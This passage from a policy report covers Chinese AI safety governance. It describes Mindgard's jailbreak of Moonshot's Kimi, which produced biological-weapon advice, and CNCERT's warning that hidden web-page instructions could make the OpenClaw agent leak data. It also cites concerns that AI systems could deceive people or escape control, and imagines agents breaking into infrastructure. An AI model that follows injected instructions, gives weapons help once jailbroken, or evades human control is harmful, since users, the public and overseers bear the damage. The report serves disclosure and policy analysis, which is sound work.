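| 27 July | Mindgard emails Moonshot, on the day that Moonshot publishes Kimi K3's weights |
| Early August | Mindgard writes again |
| September | The BBC asks Moonshot for comment, and Moonshot contacts Mindgard for the first time |
| 12 September | Mindgard publishes its findings |
| Late September | Moonshot says it is conducting an internal review |

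Moonshot therefore took at least five weeks to reply to the first email, and did so only after a question from a journalist. The delay is harder to defend than the weakness itself, because every developer's models have some jailbreak and repairing one can take a long time, while acknowledging an email takes a few minutes. Chinese companies can act promptly on outside warnings, as DeepSeek did in 2025 when it quickly closed its exposed database.

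K3's weights weren't public until 27 July, so Mindgard almost certainly tested K3 Swarm through Moonshot's service. Moonshot's servers would have processed the requests about biological weapons, and the company could have flagged the user if it was monitoring for such requests. No report of the case mentions that Moonshot noticed anything. It may have flagged the conversations without telling anyone, but if it had already seen the problem, it would have had good reason to answer the email.

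Moonshot told Mindgard that its models had shown a "high refusal rate" for such requests in internal testing. This and Mindgard's findings could both be true, since DeepSeek V4-Pro also refused direct requests in FAR.AI's tests but complied under attack. Moonshot's refusal rate would be relevant if its testers had used jailbreaks as strong as Mindgard's, but it is unclear from the press accounts whether they did.

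Mint's *China's Kimi AI models bypass guardrails on bioweapons, assassinations* points out that the researchers did not establish that the information would work, so it is unclear how dangerous the answers were. The test shows that the safeguards failed, but not that Kimi could help someone build a weapon. Mindgard also sells security testing, so it gains from an alarming result. It also believed that hackers could use a jailbroken K2.6 to run programs on Moonshot's computers and connect to the internet. That would be a danger of the hosted service, which Moonshot could detect and fix for every user at once.

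Moonshot said it welcomed outside scrutiny and was discussing the findings with Mindgard. According to the Israeli news site ynet, it also criticised the decision to publish them. Publication can help attackers, especially when copies of a model are already circulating and the developer can't correct them. But Mindgard waited 47 days after its first email, two days longer than the period in Stanford CRFM's example of a good disclosure policy. Garraghan said that Mindgard had also held back the main details of its method. If researchers couldn't publish until a company answered them, people who use its models might never learn of the problem.

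The reports from late September don't include the review's results. Its value depends on whether Moonshot changes both how it handles such warnings and how its models respond. Kimi K3.1 Pro, released in October, was trained on less cyberattack material, but that doesn't address the biological advice that Mindgard obtained.

### The OpenClaw warnings

Chinese authorities responded faster and more publicly to problems with OpenClaw, a free agent program that people install on their own computer or on a rented cloud server and connect to a language model. Its nickname in China is "the lobster". OpenClaw can read web pages, handle files and run commands, so a mistake or an attack can do more damage than a bad answer from a chatbot. AI Safety in China, Concordia AI's newsletter, describes a series of official steps in early 2026:

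1. On 5 February the industry ministry's vulnerability database warned of relatively high security risks in certain versions.
2. In mid-March CNCERT, the national cybersecurity emergency team, warned that hidden instructions on web pages could make OpenClaw leak data. It also warned of malicious plug-ins, known vulnerabilities and the danger that the agent might misunderstand its user.
3. A week later the Ministry of State Security published a "Safe Lobster Farming Manual", which added the risk that OpenClaw could spread misinformation.
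4. CNCERT then issued separate guidance for ordinary users, businesses, cloud providers and developers. TC260, the standards committee, drafted a guide to the safe installation, use and removal of the program.

Posts about the ministry's manual passed a million views on the social network Xiaohongshu, and people forwarded a *People's Daily* report on CNCERT's warning more than 100,000 times on WeChat. Researchers from CAICT, Shanghai Jiao Tong University and Nanjing University also disclosed a vulnerability and provided a fix. China evidently has working channels for finding flaws in AI software and telling the public about them.

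However, these channels belong mainly to the state, and they work best for conventional security problems, such as a faulty plug-in, which resembles the software flaws that CNCERT has handled for years. They are less suited to a model that gives good advice on pathogens, a problem that no installation guide will correct.

The AI Industry Alliance, which is also behind the Chinese safety commitments, focused on cloud providers and began to collect their best practices and test the security of their services. This focus makes sense because providers can offer thousands of customers a safer default version, or cut off a server that attacks others. Thirteen Chinese companies had already signed the alliance's commitments on agent safety in early February. The newsletter describes what the authorities and the alliance did, but not how individual providers responded, so it is unclear how much the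 warnings changed their services.

Alibaba, Tencent, Baidu and ByteDance develop models and also rent out computing power, including to people who run open-weight models. They could therefore recover some of the monitoring that a developer loses when it publishes a model's weights, for example by investigating a customer whose server starts scanning other networks. But they would see much less of what the customer asks the model than if they ran it themselves, and they would see nothing if the customer used a foreign company's server or a machine at home.

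## Participation in international AI governance

Since 2023, China has joined most of the main international discussions of AI risk, usually represented by its government or a small circle of academics and less often by the companies that build the models. A minister can sign a declaration on catastrophic risk without changing how a company such as Moonshot tests its next model, so state participation is weak evidence of how the companies behave.

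### Three kinds of participant

The Chinese state sends leaders and ministers to summits, negotiates with other governments and signs declarations. Academics and research institutes advise on international reports and meet foreign scientists at expert dialogues. Companies can sign pledges, send staff to meetings and exchange safety information with competitors.

These groups overlap. *How Some of China's Top AI Thinkers Built Their Own AI Safety Institute* (Singer, Elmgren and Guest, 2025) explains that academics often advise China's leaders and that university presidents are generally Communist Party officials. Universities also have ties to companies. Z.ai, for example, grew out of a research group at Tsinghua University. But a professor who signs a warning about AI usually has no power over what a company releases.

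The table lists the main roles each group has played. A dash doesn't mean that nobody from the group attended.

| Venue | State | Academics and institutes | Companies |
|---|---|---|---|
| Center for AI Safety statement on extinction risk, May 2023 | – | Leading scientists signed | Some business leaders signed |
| Bletchley Park summit, November 2023 | Signed the declaration | Senior scientists attended | Alibaba and Tencent attended |
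| Seoul summit, May 2024 | Did not sign the ministerial statement | – | Z.ai signed the company commitments |
| Paris summit, February 2025 | Signed the final statement, unlike the US and UK | Launched China's counterpart to foreign AI safety institutes | MiniMax and 01.AI had just joined the Seoul commitments |
| New Delhi summit, February 2026 | Endorsed the declaration | – | – |
| International AI Safety Report, 2025 and 2026 | Nominated an adviser for the second edition | Advised on and helped to write both editions | No Chinese developer among the second edition's industry reviewers |
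| International Dialogues on AI Safety, since 2023 | – | Helped to lead the meetings and signed their statements | A co-founder of StepFun signed in 2025 |
| World AI Conference (WAIC), Shanghai, yearly | The premier opened it in 2025, and Xi Jinping in 2026 | Organised safety sessions | Exhibited their models |
| EU Code of Practice, 2025 | – | – | No Chinese company among the first signatories |
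| Frontier Model Forum, since 2023 | – | – | Founded by four American companies |
| China-US AI dialogue, 2026 | A vice-premier led the Chinese side | – | – |

Zhu Yibo, a co-founder of StepFun, is the clearest example of a Chinese developer taking part in an expert dialogue. In July 2025 he signed the "Shanghai Consensus", a statement by Chinese and foreign scientists at the fourth International Dialogue on AI Safety. Concordia AI reports that the Shanghai Consensus warned of growing evidence that future systems may deceive people and escape their control. It called on frontier developers to provide assurance that their models are safe, and called for verifiable red lines for AI behaviour.

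Zhu's signature shows that someone senior at StepFun took these dangers seriously. It doesn't bind the company, which has signed neither the Seoul nor the Chinese commitments. If StepFun published the kind of assurance requested in the statement, outsiders could see whether its co-founder's concern had affected its work.

Other company staff may take part without outsiders knowing. At WAIC in 2025, Concordia AI, the Carnegie Endowment and several universities' research centres held a workshop on early warning and crisis coordination. People from industry attended, but the organisers used the Chatham House rule, which forbids participants from revealing who was there. The rule helps people speak openly about incidents, but it also prevents outsiders from learning which companies were willing to do so.

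The last two company venues in the table require more than attendance. A developer that signs the safety chapter of the EU's Code of Practice commits to assessing systemic risks and reporting serious incidents. The list of signatories that the European Commission published in August 2025 included no Chinese company. However, a company can follow the Code without signing it, and DeepSeek's risk policy closely resembles the Code.

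The Frontier Model Forum lets its members exchange information about threats and vulnerabilities. Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI founded it, and Amazon and Meta joined in 2024. China's industry had no such platform as of January 2026, according to CAICT.

### The China AI Safety and Development Association

The British and American governments announced the first AI safety institutes at the Bletchley summit. Several Chinese groups then competed to set up a counterpart. During 2024, would-be institutes appeared in Beijing and Shanghai, along with websites that claimed to represent a national one. The competition ended in February 2025, when the China AI Safety and Development Association (CnAISDA) debuted at a side event of the Paris summit.

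CnAISDA is a network of existing organisations, like its counterparts in Canada, France and India. Its members include Tsinghua University, the Beijing Academy of Artificial Intelligence, Shanghai AI Laboratory and CAICT. Tsinghua is at its centre and supplies its postal address and telephone number. Singer and colleagues argue that creating a network spared the government from having to choose just one of the institutions that wanted the role.

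The China Center for Information Industry Development, which is under the industry ministry, is a surprising member because it had previously played little part in international AI policy. Singer and colleagues suggest that it may provide administrative support, or represent industrial development interests alongside members more concerned with safety.

The same study describes three kinds of member, none of them companies: universities, government-backed research centres and research groups under the industry ministry. As of June 2025, when the study appeared, CnAISDA did not test companies' models. Its main job was to represent China abroad, whereas the British and American institutes also evaluate models. Several members, including CAICT and Shanghai AI Laboratory, do run tests, but they did so before the network existed.

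Foreign institutes can therefore discuss loss of control with a Chinese counterpart, but that counterpart has no test results of its own to share and no known power to make Moonshot or ByteDance provide any.

CnAISDA has official backing. In July 2025 Huo Fupeng, who heads a centre at China's economic planning agency, said several institutions had established it "with the support of the government". According to Concordia AI, this was the first public confirmation by an official. Huo was speaking at WAIC's first plenary session on safety, which CnAISDA organised. CAICT presented the Chinese industry's revised safety commitments at the same session, and this is the network's closest known link with companies' own practices.

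### Xi Jinping at WAIC and the World AI Cooperation Organization

Xi Jinping opened the 2026 conference in Shanghai on 17 July. It was the first time he had attended in person, according to *China's Xi Jinping calls for AI development cooperation* (Vaid, 2026). He called for openness and opposed rule of AI by any one country (*Xi Jinping calls for 'openness', opposes 'one country' rule in AI*, South China Morning Post, 2026). On safety, he said countries should put in place laws, regulations, technical monitoring and emergency response systems.

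Xi also announced the World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization (WAICO). China's premier, Li Qiang, had proposed such a body at the previous year's conference, with a tentative headquarters in Shanghai. Its three original goals were to deepen cooperation on innovation, narrow the gap between countries with and without advanced AI, and coordinate governance.

Chatham House counts 29 founding members, including Brazil, Indonesia, South Africa, Pakistan and Russia, and places all of them in the Global South. China plans to offer about 5,000 training opportunities through cooperation centres linked to groups such as the African Union and the Association of Southeast Asian Nations.

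These plans would help more countries use AI, but none concerns testing Chinese models for severe risks. WAICO might still become useful for such testing. The Global AI Governance Action Plan, which WAIC released in 2025, proposed shared platforms for safety tests that different countries would recognise. It also proposed a global framework for sharing information about threats, and safety guidelines for open-source communities. Concordia AI pointed out at the time that no named body was responsible for carrying out the plan.

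WAICO could fill that role, and its members have a practical interest in the results. A ministry in Senegal or Malaysia that runs a downloaded Chinese model needs to know what the developer tested. There is no sign yet that WAICO's members have jointly asked for this information, but doing so would give Chinese companies a commercial reason to provide it.

Elsewhere at the conference, Concordia AI held a Frontier and Agentic AI Safety Forum. Its summary lists five speakers: the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio, the American scholar Alondra Nelson, Zhou Bowen of Shanghai AI Laboratory, Xue Lan of Tsinghua University and the UN technology envoy Amandeep Singh Gill. They discussed open weights, recursive self-improvement and global governance. Only Zhou leads an organisation that builds large models, and that organisation, a state-backed laboratory, is not one of the nine leading developers.

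WAIC is also a trade fair. China Daily's *WAIC ends in Shanghai on a high note* (2026) reports that WAIC drew representatives of 102 countries and international organisations, more than 400,000 visits and a record 20.36 billion yuan ($3 billion) in intended purchases. Moonshot had a stand for Kimi K3, which it had launched the day before WAIC opened. A company's presence at WAIC therefore does not show that it joined the safety discussions.

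### The China-US AI dialogue

The American and Chinese governments held their first talks on AI risk in Geneva in May 2024. China had been reluctant, partly because of American export controls. In ChinaTalk's *Xi-Trump to talk AI Safety, Huh?*, a participant on the American side recalls that Beijing changed its approach after realising that other countries expected the two powers to show leadership, and that it had little to lose by talking.

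The Geneva meeting achieved little. According to the Carnegie Endowment, the United States sent technical experts to discuss extreme risks, while China sent foreign policy experts who wanted the export controls lifted. Direct talks on AI safety then stopped for two years.

| Date (2026) | Step |
|---|---|
| 13 to 15 May | Trump visits Beijing, and the two presidents agree to start an intergovernmental dialogue on AI |
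| Around 20 September | Officials hold a first exchange on AI during trade talks in the United States |
| Late September | Trump and Xi agree in Washington on a channel for reporting AI incidents and a further exchange by November |
| 19 November | Trump and Xi discuss AI in Shenzhen |
| 27 November | Scheduled date of the second exchange between officials |

Concordia AI's *China-US launch AI dialogue. Chinese experts are cautiously optimistic* describes the May agreement as a possible end to the freeze. Vice-Premier He Lifeng and US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent led the September exchange, the first result of the agreement. China's commerce ministry confirmed on 24 September that the exchange took place within the two countries' trade consultations, Yicai reported.

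United Daily News' *中美人工智慧對話 登場* gave 27 November as the date for the second round. It is unclear whether officials met that day, so only the September exchange is known to have taken place.

Linking AI to trade gives the talks regular meetings and senior attention, but it also means that disputes about chips or tariffs could disrupt them. Kimmel, a former American diplomat, warns of this in *How Trump and Xi Can Do AI Safety*, writing that unrelated issues derailed some past efforts and that others turned into exchanges of grievances. McGuire is more pessimistic, arguing in *How Trump Should Approach AI Talks With China* that Beijing will not negotiate on AI safety in good faith, and that only a narrow dialogue combined with strong pressure through export controls could change its position.

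The main result in Shenzhen concerned military AI. Bessent said afterwards that the presidents had agreed humans should always be involved in military decisions that use AI, according to AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026). The Chinese account was more general. The state news agency Xinhua quoted Xi as saying that the two countries should prevent security risks and keep AI under human control, according to Rediff's *Humans Will Always Control AI In Military Situations* (2026). TechRadar's *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* notes that neither government has explained how anyone would monitor compliance.

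Two other subjects, one of which is testing, could affect companies such as DeepSeek and Alibaba more directly. On 10 November, before leaving for China, Bessent said he expected the two sides to exchange best practices for evaluating advanced models before release, according to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026). China would have much to learn from such an exchange, since one of its officials had said in September that the country urgently needed regular professional testing of models.

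The other is the incident channel, a direct line between the two governments that could help prevent a dangerous misunderstanding. The Straits Times' *What to expect from US-China AI safety talks* cites researcher Christopher LaRoche, who imagines AI agents breaking into sensitive American or Chinese infrastructure. Neither government would have a clear way to assure the other that the attack was not deliberate.

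However, governments can only use the channel to share what they know. If a Chinese developer's agent attacked an American server, the developer would have to notice and tell its regulator before the Chinese government could report the attack.

A preview of the November talks suggests that some Chinese participants want firm rules. 玉渊谭天's *中美11月人工智能对话谈什么*, published by a social media account linked to China's state broadcaster, proposed three topics:

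1. **Grading risks.** The two countries would agree on what counts as a major risk, and which kinds of model behaviour amount to a serious loss of control.
2. **Reporting incidents.** They would decide which incidents to report, how quickly and with what information, and what happens if one side fails to report.
3. **Wider participation.** China would take a full part in discussions of AI governance, and more countries would have a voice.

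The second topic would matter most for monitoring. If the Chinese government promised to report an escaped model within a fixed time, it would need its companies to report to it even faster. In Caixin's *中美人工智能对话，下一步该谈什么* (2026), Abiri argued on 24 November that the next topic should be what developers must do before they release a system. The dialogue would then cover whether companies test their models, which the agreements so far don't address.

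### Chinese responses to calls for a slowdown

Some American laboratories have asked the industry to move more slowly. In September 2026 Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, published *We Must Pace the Frontier*, which called for global cooperation and for companies to coordinate how fast they develop AI. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, agreed that frontier AI development needed pacing.

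Huawei's Eric Xu gave the most direct answer from Chinese business, suggesting that Chinese developers might have to speed up before they could feel the risks that worried the Americans. Huawei makes AI chips and would lose sales if its customers slowed down. But Xu's view also reflects a real difference in position, because the Americans would keep their lead of about half a year if every company slowed down equally.

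Chinese officials have mostly responded to the dangers of AI and said little about the speed of its development. Xi's remarks in Shenzhen concerned coordination and human control, and the three topics proposed for the November talks didn't include a limit on the pace of development. The American government wasn't asking for one either. In Shenzhen, Trump said the United States opposed any "globalist" regulation of AI and would not allow it, according to Veja's *O pedido de Xi Jinping aos EUA para manter a IA*. Chinese officials therefore had a proposal from American companies, but no offer from Washington to make those companies slow down too.

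Distrust makes an agreement harder still. Kimmel cites an opinion piece published in Chinese state media before the September summit, which claimed that the United States had conflated AI safety with a geopolitical blockade. Someone who believes this would see a call to slow down as another export control. American sceptics such as McGuire worry that China would use safety talks to win concessions and then carry on as before.

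A ban on particular dangers may be easier to agree on than a general slowdown. The Shanghai Consensus called for red lines on how AI systems behave, and several of the Chinese experts who signed it are well connected in government. TC260's latest framework also warns about AI systems that improve themselves. A rule against self-improvement without human supervision would limit every developer in the same way, whether it was ahead or behind. But the two governments would still need a way to check what happens in each other's laboratories.

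### What participation proves

Attending a meeting takes little effort, so it is weak evidence of safety work. State participation is most useful as a clue to future rules. If China agrees to exchange testing methods or report incidents, its regulators may later require companies to help.

Some Chinese academics who take part in international AI governance take the most severe dangers of AI seriously. Andrew Yao, a Turing Award-winning computer scientist at Tsinghua, told WAIC in 2024 that humanity would certainly be eliminated if it did nothing about AI. Zheng Nanning, who briefed the Politburo on AI in April 2025, warned at WAIC that July that AI in charge of its own training could develop beyond human control. The briefing shows that someone with these concerns had access to China's leaders, but not that he raised them there or that the leaders agreed.

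Companies' participation in international AI governance has so far been a poor guide to what they do about safety. Z.ai and MiniMax signed the Seoul commitments but had apparently published no safety framework by mid-2026, while DeepSeek published a risk policy without having signed them.

Some researchers think international contact works indirectly, by spreading ideas that companies and regulators later adopt. Singer and colleagues present CnAISDA as an example. Chinese scientists signed statements with foreign colleagues and attended the Bletchley summit, where they saw governments set up institutes to test models. They then built a Chinese counterpart, though no treaty required it. The Chinese industry's commitments, which share much of their language with the Seoul text, also fit this explanation.

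The same study gives reasons to doubt that the ideas have had much effect in China. It argues that the government probably supported CnAISDA mainly to gain a place in international discussions, while its immediate priority was economic growth. By June 2025, the network's foreign engagement had not led to rigorous safety evaluations of Chinese frontier models.

Both views are partly right, and developments since 2025 have made the first more convincing. Chinese guidance now covers many of the dangers that concern foreign safety researchers, but it isn't binding.

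DeepSeek's risk policy, which includes rules for releasing models, may be the best example of international ideas reaching a Chinese company. Concordia AI, a Beijing institute whose staff helped write the International AI Safety Report, co-wrote the risk framework that DeepSeek reportedly drew on. But the evidence for that link is weak, and European law could also explain the policy.

Moonshot may be another example, though it involves outside testing rather than a meeting. Three months after the British and American institutes published their findings on Kimi K3, the company announced K3.1 Pro, which had less training on cyberattacks. The timing is consistent with foreign testing having influenced Moonshot, but the company also had commercial and regulatory reasons to act, and it did not credit the foreign tests in its reported account.
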